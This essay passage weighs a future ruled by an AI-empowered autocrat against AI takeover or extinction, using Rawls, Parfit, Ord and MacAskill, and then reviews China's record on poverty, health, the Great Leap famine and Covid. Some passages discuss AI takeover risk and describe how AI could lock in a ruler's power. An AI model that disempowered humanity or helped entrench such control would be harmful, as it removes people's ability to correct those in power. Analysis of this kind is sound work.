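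But this priority applies only under "reasonably favorable conditions", which means that people could establish these liberties and make full use of them if the political will existed. Whether they could depends on the society's culture, its experience of running institutions, and its wealth, though its level of economic development "need not be especially high". A very poor country might therefore have an excuse for restricting liberty, but a ruler who could allow elections and simply doesn't want to has no such excuse.

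Rawls originally had an economic reason for the priority of liberty as well. Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, a course handout, reproduces the passage from *A Theory of Justice*. As living conditions improve, further wealth satisfies only less urgent wants, while people become better able to use their liberties and more insistent on having them. Beyond some point, it becomes irrational to give up liberty for more wealth. On this reasoning, an autocrat who makes his subjects richer weakens his material excuse for keeping them unfree.

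Rawls later withdrew this argument because he decided that a gradual decline in the importance of wealth doesn't fit a strict ranking that puts the interest in liberty first. On his revised view, the excuse for limiting liberty disappears as soon as conditions are good enough, rather than fading as people get richer. On either view, it is gone long before anyone reaches the wealth that advanced AI might bring.

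The economic argument can also stand without Rawls, though it needs more care than he gave it. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as satisfaction did in the earlier model of the greedy ruler. An extra $1,000 a year then adds about seventy times as much wellbeing for someone on $1,000 as for someone on $100,000, but doubling their incomes adds the same amount for both. If unfreedom doubled everyone's income, the rich would have as much reason to accept it as the poor. The excuse for unfreedom weakens as incomes rise only if wellbeing levels off faster than a logarithm. If wellbeing is $-1/Y$, for instance, where $Y$ is income in thousands of dollars, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 and going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005.

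High living standards can excuse repression only if the repression helps produce them. The government of a poor country may claim that it can't industrialise while unions strike and the opposition blocks new dams. Once AI does the work, strikes no longer stop production, and it is hard to see how censorship would increase output.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the most famous objection to Rawls's priority of liberty in 1973. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or what they would want from life. Hart compares the worst positions they might end up in. If a society may trade political liberties for wealth, the worst position belongs to someone who longs to use those liberties and cares nothing for the extra money. If it may not, the worst position belongs to a fairly poor person who would gladly have given up the vote to be richer.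 Hart didn't see how people who didn't know their own desires could tell which position was worse.

The comparison is easier if AI makes everyone rich with or without an autocrat, because Hart's poor person then no longer exists, while the would-be dissident is as frustrated as ever.

Rawls conceded that Hart was right to be unconvinced and offered a new argument for the priority of liberty. He now regarded citizens as free and equal persons, able to act from a sense of justice and to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. He argued that they need the basic liberties to develop and use these powers. This is a better argument but perhaps a narrower one, because Rawls addresses it to people who already share the convictions of a modern democracy. A defender of one-party rule who doesn't see citizens that way can consistently reject it.

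On Rawls's view, the autocrat-controlled future is wrong because it is unjust, and its subjects' contentment doesn't make it less unjust. He forbids trading liberty for prosperity, but his principles don't cover trading it for survival, because they are for choosing among ways to arrange a society, and extinction isn't one of them. Elsewhere in *A Theory of Justice* he does compare unfreedom with death. He thought it could be an advance if city-states that had always killed their prisoners of war agreed to enslave them instead, partly because they would presumably abandon slavery in time. A permanent autocracy would never be abandoned, so the passage gives only limited support for preferring it to extinction.

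### Worse than no future?

One opponent of strict worldwide controls on AI chips, who has advised the US government on chip exports, goes further than any of these philosophers. The writer fears that whoever ran the controls could use them to stay in power permanently, and thinks this could plausibly be worse than humanity having no future, because it could include vast suffering and a great loss of liberty.

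This would change how much takeover risk is worth accepting by racing. On a scale where a takeover that kills everyone is 0 and a good future is 100, someone who counts unfreedom as a major loss might put the autocrat-controlled future at 40. They should then accept up to 12 extra percentage points of takeover risk to cut the risk of autocracy by 20 points. If they put that future at minus 10, the limit rises to 22 points, which means accepting a larger increase in extinction risk than the reduction in autocracy risk.

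Enough suffering could certainly make a future worse than nothing, but a hedonist would agree, and the reason has little to do with political freedom. Testing the claim about liberty requires imagining a future without that suffering, in which people are healthy, long-lived and rich but can neither dissent nor vote. It is hard to believe that their lives would be worse than no life at all. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Most of them are much poorer than the people in this imagined future, and it would be absurd to conclude that the world would be better without them.

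Permanent autocracy is a larger loss than temporary autocracy because it removes the chance of recovering political freedom. This makes the future worse than a free one, but permanence doesn't make good lives bad. If each generation's lives are worth living, adding more generations doesn't make the future worse than one with no people.

People's willingness to risk their lives for freedom is weak evidence for the claim. Someone who joins an uprising accepts some chance of death for some chance of freedom, often for the sake of their children. That is very different from preferring certain death for everyone, including those children.

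The claim is more plausible as a claim about risk, because nobody can guarantee that the ruler will be kind. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a comfortable autocracy 40, and a cruel one, with torture on a vast scale, minus 400. Permanent autocracy is a worse bet than extinction if the chance of cruelty is above 40/440, or about 9 percent. If the cruel version is worth minus 4,000, a chance of one percent is enough. In this calculation, losing the vote matters mainly because people then cannot remove a cruel ruler.

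## The case that the long-run future outweighs both

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he expected most people to see the largest gap between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last one percent would also prevent all the happiness that later generations could have had.

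Many more generations could follow ours. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has about a million years left if it lasts as long as a typical species, and more if it can reach other stars. Suppose ten billion people are alive at once and each lives for a century. A million years then contains a hundred trillion lives, and people alive today make up less than a ten-thousandth of them. On the total view, nearly all the value of an autocrat-controlled future then lies in what a lasting civilisation does with its resources, so neither the comfort nor the liberty of people now alive can settle how good that future would be. Philosophers use the term "longtermists" for people who give the distant future this much weight.

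### A catastrophe few people would mind

Humanity could survive and still lose most of that value. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe. One kind is an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord gave Fitch the example of a totalitarian regime that rises to global power and enslaves people.

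A rich and comfortable autocracy hardly fits that description, but it might still count. In an online exchange, one participant said the future probably wouldn't be democratic, but saw no reason to assume it would be a dystopia. They said the average person in Hanoi, the capital of one-party Vietnam, doesn't feel they are living through a catastrophe. The other participant agreed about Hanoi, but thought a world like present-day Hanoi everywhere and forever could very plausibly be an existential catastrophe, because it would rule out something far better. On this reading, Ord's word "terrible" is misleading, because the future only has to be terrible compared with the better one it rules out.

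The EA Forum's entry on dystopias applies this to classical utilitarians, who care only about the balance of happiness over suffering. Even if everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, a classical utilitarian could call that future a dystopia if it ruled out a world designed to contain as much happiness as possible. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future with a tiny share of the attainable value need not be barren or hollow, because our own world with all its pain removed might not have a larger share.

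### Moral progress under one party

Delaney applies similar reasoning to China. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts fairly high average welfare but argues that such a future would miss most of the value it could have had. Delaney assumes that the best futures look very different from the present, so reaching them requires much moral reflection and some new moral ideas. In recent centuries, such ideas have led people to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Delaney's impression is that most of these ideas came from the West and reached China late or not at all.

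The next such ideas are more likely to come from a society where many views compete, whereas under the CCP one or a few leaders would probably keep nearly all the power. If there is a moral truth to discover, Delaney doubts that Xi Jinping Thought, the party's official doctrine, is a complete account of it. Even if there isn't, Delaney thinks most people would prefer the ideas a more pluralistic society came up with. In a civilisation spread across the universe, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous.

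The evidence about where moral ideas come from is thin. When a commenter asked for a source for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, Delaney admitted that the claim was "vibes-based". Delaney also concedes that the Soviet Union was arguably ahead of the West for a time on equality between men and women. Joseph Chu points out that the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school of philosophy, had a theory very similar to utilitarianism long before utilitarianism. Delaney allows that concern for animals may simply come with wealth. Another commenter suggests that China, being pragmatic, might switch to meat substitutes sooner than the United States, where they could become a political issue.

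Taiwan is better evidence because it shares much of China's cultural heritage. Delaney thinks it does much better than the mainland on pluralism and moral innovation, which suggests that the obstacle is one-party rule rather than Chinese culture. But Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, so it also shows that an autocracy can reform. Longtermists worry about an autocracy that could never reform. This would be a case of lock-in, their term for a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it.

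So far, dictators have died and have been unable to control what their successors believed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how AI could remove both limits. A ruler could train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He could also design the beings who came after him to endorse his regime, so that he wouldn't need to watch them. He wouldn't need all of this at the start. If he could secure his power for ten years, he could use that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and then for forty.

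### A small target

How bad a locked-in moral error would be depends on how close to perfect a future must be to capture most of the possible value. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think it must be very close. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they compare humanity to a ship trying to find a small and distant island. They estimate that even if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5 to 10 percent of its possible value.

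They support this with a model in which the value of a future is the product of many factors, each above 0 and at most 1. The factors might include how a civilisation treats digital minds, how many people it creates and what it takes a good life to be. A future that scores 0.8 on ten such factors achieves only

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11,$$

or about a tenth of the best possible value. If the value were the average of the factors, the same future would achieve 80 percent. So much depends on whether moral errors multiply. Some of them plausibly do, since the misery of a trillion digital workers could spoil a world that had got everything else right. Others, such as a shortage of good music, probably don't. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors can't be negative, although humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing.

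An autocrat might still bring about a near-best future if careful thought led everyone to the same correct morality. His superintelligent advisers would work out what was best, and he would do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, though they found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed it. Moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, if they exist, will probably seem strange to most people, and a ruler could learn them without caring or avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

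They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works only if someone with the right values has something to trade, which is less likely when fewer people hold power. Suppose one person in a million would arrive at the right values and act on them. If eight billion people shared power, about eight thousand of them would be such people. A ruling circle of a hundred people, chosen at random, would have about one chance in ten thousand of including at least one.

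Sharing power among many groups also has dangers, because groups that can bargain can make threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that on many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value. A lone ruler has nobody to extort, which is one of the few points in favour of autocracy.

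None of this shows whether an autocrat-controlled future would be better or worse than an AI takeover. Forethought points out that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. A longtermist who thinks a takeover would be worse must therefore think the AI systems would make worse use of the universe than the autocrat would.

### Freedom as a way to correct mistakes

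An autocrat whom nobody may criticise is unlikely to find out that he is wronging someone he has never thought about. The philosopher Evan Williams distinguishes the material catastrophe that victims suffer from the moral catastrophe of the society that wrongs them. A society can therefore be in a moral catastrophe while most of its members live very well. Root Quarterly's *The Long Reflection* (2020), an extract from Ord's book, cites the billions of animals in the meat industry, whose treatment people have only recently begun to see as an injustice.

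This is a reason to want political freedom even when living standards are good. People who hold power in a free society have to defend their moral views against opponents. Forethought thinks moral progress often depends on that pressure, which a dictator can avoid. But free speech helps most when the victims of a moral error can speak for themselves. Slaves, women and ethnic minorities won their rights partly by persuading, protesting and striking. Farmed animals can't do any of this, and free and unfree countries together now slaughter more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year. People could also design digital minds that never complain. So the worst moral errors might last a long time even in a free society, although other people could at least object on the victims' behalf.

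*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the law and philosophy scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, makes the fullest case for keeping democracy for this reason. Elections let people remove a bad ruler without bloodshed and reverse a bad policy. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, because they can see that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they might win next time. Goldstein and Salib think these advantages will matter more in the far future, when it will be harder to tell which policies are good and a dictator might live for a very long time.

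Goldstein and Salib also value democracy as a way for people with different morals to live together. To get anything done, citizens have to face other people's values and compromise. A group could protect its beliefs by avoiding everyone else, but it would probably lose influence to groups that argued for theirs. They acknowledge that this process produces moral progress only if open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

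Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill and Moorhouse about missing the best futures, because they think longtermists pay too little attention to institutions. They say Marx made a similar mistake. He saw that early industry pushed down wages and concentrated capital, but he didn't foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. They also note that the standard argument for lock-in assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. That is a good reason to doubt that lock-in will happen, but it no longer applies once an autocrat has decisive power, because his government would be such an institution.

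Someone who values freedom only as a means might give it up for a more effective means. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of people with excellent morals who seize power and have a 20 percent chance of achieving half of all possible value, which averages out to 10 percent. Liberal institutions certain to achieve 45 percent would do much better on average, even though they could never reach half.

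Goldstein and Salib have a similar worry about the long reflection, Ord and MacAskill's proposal that humanity first make itself safe and then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would be about 360 times larger after two centuries, so avoiding irreversible change for that long might require a ban on ordinary growth, and perhaps on settling space.

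Goldstein and Salib don't think their case depends much on moral progress, because markets make people better off even when buyers and sellers are selfish. But markets respond only to those who have something to spend, and a chicken or a digital servant has nothing. If most future beings are in that position, moral progress matters more than Goldstein and Salib think.

### Doubts about the alternative and about the scale

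Delaney's conclusion favours an American lead only if the West stays pluralistic. Wei Dai doubts that it will, arguing in the comments on Delaney's post that Western government may not survive AGI wherever it is first built. In Dai's view, the cheapest way to run an economy would be to fill it with copies of one AGI that share its values, and today's variety of values would disappear. When another commenter asked whether the United States would remain a democracy, Delaney replied that a risk of losing democracy is still better than not having it in the first place. That is true, but the size of the risk matters. If an American-led future had an 80% chance of ending up just as closed, the expected gain from an American lead would be only a fifth of what it would be if that future were certain to stay open.

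A commenter called titotal thinks Delaney wrongly treats the party's present values as permanent, because the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. AI might change it again, for instance by giving people more time to discuss moral philosophy. Delaney answers that superintelligent AI could also be used to lock values in. History partly supports both views. Mao suppressed private business, and the party changed course only after he died in 1976, when his successors allowed it again within a few years. A ruler with advanced AI might not die, so a similar change might not happen.

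Other critics reject the longtermist scale. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* complains that longtermists would regard a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years as a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. A longtermist can reply that "catastrophe" only means a large loss compared with what was possible. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint, because on the total view that loss could be greater than the loss from a war.

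Someone with a person-affecting view has a principled reason to reject the comparison, because people who never exist lose nothing. Most people born under the autocrat centuries from now also couldn't complain that a free world would have been better for them, because different couples would have met in that world and had different children. On this view, the lives of people who will exist either way, including their comfort and liberty, matter most.

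Lock-in could still harm people alive today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the major challenges AI will bring, and note that these challenges matter even to someone who cares only about the next few decades. They also expect that AI could greatly lengthen healthy lives. People alive today might then spend centuries under the same ruler.

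## What China's record shows about poverty, health and lifespan

The case for living standards assumes that a government nobody can vote out might still make ordinary people much better off. China's government has done this on a larger scale than any other. In 1981, 88 percent of Chinese people lived on less than $1.90 a day at 2011 prices, the former international line for extreme poverty. By the end of 2018, 0.3 percent did. These figures come from *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), by the World Bank and the Development Research Center of the State Council, a Chinese government research body. Nearly 800 million people left extreme poverty in that time, almost three-quarters of the reduction worldwide.

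The study relies heavily on household surveys by China's own statistics bureau, so its figures call for some caution, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. Even if the true rate in 2018 was ten times the reported one, it was only 3 percent.

### Moving the poverty line

Estimates of how poor people were at the start depend more on the poverty line used. China's national poverty line, which covers only rural people, is 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices. By that standard, 97.5 percent of rural people were poor in 1978 and 0.6 percent in 2019. But the government used a much lower line in the 1980s, which counted only about 24 percent of rural people as poor in 1985. The official claim that 770 million people escaped poverty therefore relies on a standard that was not in use when most of them were poor.

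The international line has moved too. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised it from $2.15 a day to $3, now at 2021 prices. According to Our World in Data (2025), inflation accounts for only part of the increase, and the change added 125 million people to the world's extremely poor without making anyone poorer. China's national standard was worth about $2.30 a day at 2011 prices, or about $2.80 by 2021 after adjusting for American inflation alone. The line China used when it declared an end to extreme poverty in 2021 therefore now looks slightly low. This matters less than it might, because the joint study found that poverty also fell rapidly and continuously, though more slowly, on the older lines of $3.20 and $5.50.

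The World Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, the group China belonged to when it declared victory over extreme poverty, is now $8.30 a day, the news outlet Nukta reported. In May 2020, Li Keqiang, then China's premier, told reporters that some 600 million people had monthly incomes of about 1,000 yuan. The statistics bureau later explained that this was the average for the poorer 40 percent of households. It comes to 33 yuan a day, or very roughly $8 after adjusting for Chinese prices, which is close to the World Bank's line. This doesn't contradict the claim that extreme poverty was over, but it does mean that hundreds of millions of people were still far from comfortable.

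Many of them live in the countryside, where disposable income averaged 23,119 yuan in 2024 by official figures, against 54,188 in the cities. Others have moved to the cities without gaining the same rights as their neighbours. China's household registration system, the *hukou*, ties schooling, health insurance and other public services to a person's place of registration. About 300 million people from villages have jobs outside farming, and those who move to cities often can't enrol their children in local schools on equal terms. The World Bank and Development Research Center call for better social protection for migrants. The *hukou* also makes it harder to treat material welfare and freedom as separate outcomes, because limiting where people can settle and claim services costs them money, and those who lose the most can't vote to remove the limit.

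### Longer lives before higher incomes

Life expectancy at birth in China was 79.25 years in 2025, according to government figures in Li Hongyang's *Life expectancy, health indicators hit new highs* (2026). The American figure for 2024 was 79.0, although income per head in the United States is roughly three times as high after adjusting for prices. United Nations estimates for China are roughly a year below the government's, so it is safer to call China level with the United States than ahead of it. The United Nations puts India's life expectancy at about 72. Zhai's *China's life expectancy rises to 79* reports 4.0 infant deaths per 1,000 births in China in 2024, while the American rate is about 5.5.

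Life expectancy across Chinese counties ranged from 41 to 84 years in 2000 and from 60 to 88 in 2010, according to *The impact of health resource enhancement*. The extremes probably include some statistical noise, but the counties with the lowest life expectancy seem to have caught up a good deal.

Most of the increase in lifespan came while China was still poor. Life expectancy was in the low forties around 1950 and had reached about 66 by 1978, when the market reforms began. Reddy's *Death in China* gives comparable figures for low-income countries of 44 years in 1962 and only 52 in 1980. Babiarz and colleagues call China's gain between 1950 and 1980 the fastest sustained rise on record for any population.

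Grain output per head was almost the same in the mid-1970s as in the mid-1950s, so people weren't eating much better. But the state had run vaccination and sanitation campaigns, put children in school, and sent "barefoot doctors", villagers with brief medical training, to places that had never had a clinic. Babiarz and colleagues compared provinces over these three decades in *An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* (2015). They found that rising school enrolment and public health campaigns together were associated with 55 to 70 percent of the fall in deaths among infants and children under five. They describe the work as exploratory, and a province that built schools may have done other useful things at the same time. Still, the gains are hard to explain by income, which rose slowly.

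After 1978, incomes rose rapidly but health stopped improving. The government broke up the communes, which had paid for village health care. The share of rural production brigades with cooperative health insurance fell from 90 percent in 1977 to about a third in 1985. The demographer Judith Banister estimated that life expectancy fell from 65.1 to 64.6 years between 1978 and 1984. She also estimated that infant deaths rose sharply among girls, in part because the state now limited births and many parents wanted a son. Her numbers are uncertain, and better reporting of deaths may account for some of these changes, but later data also suggest that life expectancy rose little between 1978 and 1990. *Patterns and changes in life expectancy in China, 1990-2016* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2020) puts life expectancy at 76.3 years in 2016, 9.44 years more than in 1990. That implies about 67 years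 in 1990, compared with the World Bank's figure of 66 for 1978.

Sen and his fellow economist Jean Drèze argued that the government could withdraw a popular service abruptly because nobody could vote against it. The state had extended people's lives when it was poor, but it did less for their health as it grew richer. This counts against the argument that a wealthy ruler needs only slight goodwill to look after people, since China's leaders in the 1980s had growing resources and were not especially malicious, but had other priorities.

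### The famine

Mao began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 and moved peasants into huge communes. The harvest fell in 1959 and again in 1960, and people in the countryside starved. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths. The estimates differ largely because many deaths went unreported and because researchers must decide how many people would have died anyway. *Republic Hunger* disputes the figure of 30 million, calling it popular folklore. But even the lowest of the three estimates would make it one of the worst famines in history. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017* finds that the famine years were the only interruption to a steady global decline in deaths among children.

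Bad weather and bad farming policy reduced the harvest, but Meng and colleagues don't think this explains the deaths. They calculate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass starvation, but the food was not where people needed it. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person, which was not the case in normal years.

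They attribute this to the way the state collected grain. It took a larger share from productive regions and fixed the amounts in advance, based on past harvests. Suppose people in a fertile county normally grow 400 kilograms each, people in a poor county grow 250, and the state wants to leave everyone 200. It sets quotas of 200 and 50 kilograms per person. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, to 300 and about 190. If officials still collect the full quotas, people in the fertile county keep 100 kilograms each and those in the poor county keep about 140, so people starve first in the fertile county.

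Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16 percent to the political zeal of local leaders, so much of the death toll remains unexplained. People also had few ways to help themselves, because the government had banned private grain stores and private trade and stopped peasants from leaving.

The famine went on for three years because local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, no newspaper could contradict them, and the leadership believed it had far more grain than it did. China's net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959. Mao himself acknowledged in 1962 that without democracy, by which he did not mean elections, the leaders could not know what was happening below them.

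Meng and colleagues point out that over 60 percent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets. Besides China, they name the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. All three were also dictatorships, so it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to central planning and how much to the lack of a free press. A dictatorship that let people buy and sell grain might have avoided famine.

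### India's ordinary deaths

India has had no large famine since independence in 1947, despite several terrible harvests. Drèze and Sen give two reasons. The government had a procedure, dating from the 1880s, for employing hungry people on public works so that they could afford food. It also had a strong incentive to act in time, because newspapers reported the first signs of famine and the opposition would exploit any delay.

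The Bengal famine of 1943 suggests that the incentive mattered. British officials already had the procedure, but they chose not to declare a famine because doing so would have obliged them to provide relief. Drèze and Sen estimate that about three million people died. The comparison is useful, but wartime conditions were unusual and two cases cannot prove a general rule.

Drèze and Sen then made a calculation that is much less flattering to India. In the mid-1980s, 12 of every 1,000 Indians died each year, against 7 of every 1,000 Chinese. India had 781 million people, so its higher death rate meant

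$$\frac{12-7}{1000} \times 781 \text{ million} \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

extra deaths a year. In eight years, that exceeds 29.5 million, the highest estimate of the famine's toll that they considered. Even if one takes the later figure of 45 million, it needs only about twelve years. The calculation is crude, since death rates depend on how old a population is and the gap was not the same in every decade. But it would take a very large correction to reverse the result.

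These deaths were not news, so Indian voters and journalists did not stop them. Journalists write about a village where people begin to starve after a drought, but not about one where children are always underfed and a few more die than should have, and no opposition party wins an election over those deaths. Elections and a free press seem to protect people fairly well against sudden, visible disasters they can blame on the government, and less well against misery they are used to.

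A poor democracy could do roughly as much for health as Mao's government did, without the famine, though most of India did not. It would therefore be a mistake to blame India's democracy for the extra deaths. Kerala, a poor Indian state whose voters regularly threw governments out, had a life expectancy of 66 years in the late 1970s, when the Indian average was 52. It got there with public clinics, subsidised food and mass schooling, often in response to popular demands. Sri Lanka, which was also poor and held elections, did even better, reaching 70 years by 1985.

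Whether China's record looks better than India's depends partly on one's attitude to risk. Someone who compares total deaths over several decades would prefer China's, while someone who worries most about the worst a government might do would prefer India's. A ruler who can never be removed has more time to produce both steady gains and a catastrophe.

### How much credit does autocracy deserve?

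China's leaders deserve credit for the reforms after 1978, but those reforms largely allowed what the same party had banned. Farmers could keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. Private firms hired the workers that farms no longer needed, and people moved to the cities for better wages. The World Bank and Development Research Center attribute poverty reduction in China primarily to economic growth. They also credit capable government, which let local officials experiment, made them compete and rewarded those who met their targets. Democracies can do these things too, though perhaps less ruthlessly.

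The same study attributes part of the success to good starting conditions. In 1978, land was fairly equally distributed. The Chinese were also unusually healthy and well educated for such a poor population, so the reformers benefited from the schools and clinics of the Mao years. And China was so far behind its neighbours that it could grow for decades by adopting technology and methods that others had already developed.

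South Korea and Taiwan are natural comparisons because they followed a similar path earlier. Both now have more than twice China's income per head after adjusting for prices, and people live longer there, to about 84 in South Korea and 81 in Taiwan. Both are now democracies, but they were dictatorships during much of their fastest growth and democratised in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when they were already fairly prosperous. Their record therefore doesn't show that democracy would have made China rich sooner. But it does show that a country can give up autocracy without losing its gains, so having started out under autocracy is a weak reason to keep it.

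North Korea stayed poor despite having a similar culture and history to South Korea. Admirers of Chinese autocracy have to explain why autocracy in North Korea produced a famine, which probably killed about a tenth of the population according to Meng and colleagues.

### What happens when other countries change regime

Four or five Asian cases are too few to isolate the effect of a political system. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. It found that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its income per head is about 20 percent higher than it would have been otherwise.

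Countries tend to democratise after an economic slump, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of democracy with those of the slump. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate them in three ways. They compared each country with its own past while allowing for its recent income. They matched new democracies with autocracies that had similar recent income. Finally, they used the regional waves in which democracy often spreads, as in Latin America in the 1980s, because a country in such a wave may democratise because of its neighbours rather than its own economy. The three estimates were close, between 20 and 25 percent. They found no sign that democracy harms growth in poor countries, and some evidence that it raises growth through investment, schooling and health.

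A 20 percent gain in income from democracy over 25 years amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be welcome, but it is small compared with the differences in growth between autocracies. China grew at roughly 8 percent a year, a rate that multiplies income almost sevenfold in 25 years. Its boom is therefore compatible with democracy raising growth on average.

Recent work makes the benefit look less certain. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applied newer matching methods to the same data and found only weak growth effects from democratisation, although it concluded that a turn to autocracy does cause a downturn. In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), the estimated long-run effect shrinks once the analysis allows incomes to adjust differently across countries. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic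 Growth* (2025) finds that countries often change their foreign partners when they democratise. This realignment overlaps with much of the early gain, and a separate effect of democracy appears only gradually. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) finds that a common correction for errors in democracy scores overstates the effect, especially when researchers use few indicators. None of these studies suggests that democracy makes countries poorer, and a modest positive effect still seems more likely than none, but the 20 percent figure now looks optimistic.

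There may also be an error in the other direction, because autocrats can exaggerate growth more easily than elected governments can. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth with satellite measurements of night-time light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he said the exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, rather than in trade, which they can.

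If this average applied to China, reported growth of 8 percent would really be about 5.9 percent, and income would have risen roughly fourfold in 25 years instead of sevenfold. People would still have become much richer. The correction would matter more for comparing political systems, because if governments stop exaggerating when they become democratic, studies that use official figures understate democracy's effect on growth.

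The evidence on health favors democracy a little more. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, studied 15 countries that clearly became democracies between 1980 and 2000. They compared each with a weighted average of 55 lasting autocracies, weighted to resemble the country in income, education, child mortality and other measures. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in the comparisons. For a fifteen-year-old with 55 years to live, that is an extra year and eight months.

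In a separate analysis of 170 countries, Bollyky and colleagues found that democratic experience was most closely related to deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and traffic accidents. When they removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, the link with injuries and chronic diseases disappeared. Their explanation is that foreign donors pay for vaccines and child health under any regime. Several autocracies have done very well with such help, including Ethiopia and Rwanda, where life expectancy rose by at least ten years between 1996 and 2016. Treating heart disease for decades requires a working domestic health system, and a government that needs older people's votes has more reason to build one.

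China fits this pattern only in part. Bollyky and colleagues cite an assessment that its life expectancy was lower than expected for its level of development from 1980 to 2000, and that it improved only later, when the government spent more on health. That improvement still came without elections. Chen and colleagues report that people over 65 contributed most to the gains after 2002, and that fewer deaths from heart disease were the largest cause. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* notes that most studies find that democracy improves health, but a few find little or no benefit and point to income instead.

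### Covid-19

The pandemic showed many of the same strengths and weaknesses within three years. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat that patients had a disease that looked like SARS. The police reprimanded him for spreading false rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January, and they locked down Wuhan three days later. Nobody knows whether an earlier warning would have contained the virus, but as in 1959, people who knew about the danger had reason to keep quiet.

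Once the leadership had decided to act against Covid-19, it closed cities, tested whole populations and isolated infected people. By early December 2022, China had reported little more than 5,000 deaths from the disease, while the United States had reported over a million. Even if the Chinese count missed many deaths, the controls must have saved a great many lives during those years. They also confined millions of people to their homes for weeks, and in Shanghai in the spring of 2022 some ran short of food and medicine.

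After protests in several cities and outbreaks it could no longer contain, the government abruptly dropped most of its COVID controls on 7 December 2022, at the start of winter. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and the government had not approved the more effective foreign vaccines for general use. It later reported roughly 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range from about 0.7 to 4.4 million. They used university obituaries and internet searches because better data were unavailable.

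If their central estimate is right, about 1.3 in every 1,000 people died. The United States lost more than 3 per 1,000 to Covid-19, so China probably still did better than the richest large democracy. But New Zealand also closed its borders, vaccinated most of its older people before it reopened, and had hardly any excess deaths over the first three years of the pandemic. Its government had to defend its plans in parliament and in a mid-pandemic election, which it won.

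The wave of deaths in China is hard to find in the official statistics. *Average life expectancy of Chinese reaches 79.25 years in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) implies that life expectancy was 77.93 years in 2020, and *China's average life expectancy reaches 79 years in 2024* (National Health Commission of China, 2025) implies that it was 78.6 in 2023, which began in the middle of the wave. Either far fewer people died than Xiao and colleagues think, or the official figures missed many of the deaths.

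## What China's record shows about repression and self-government

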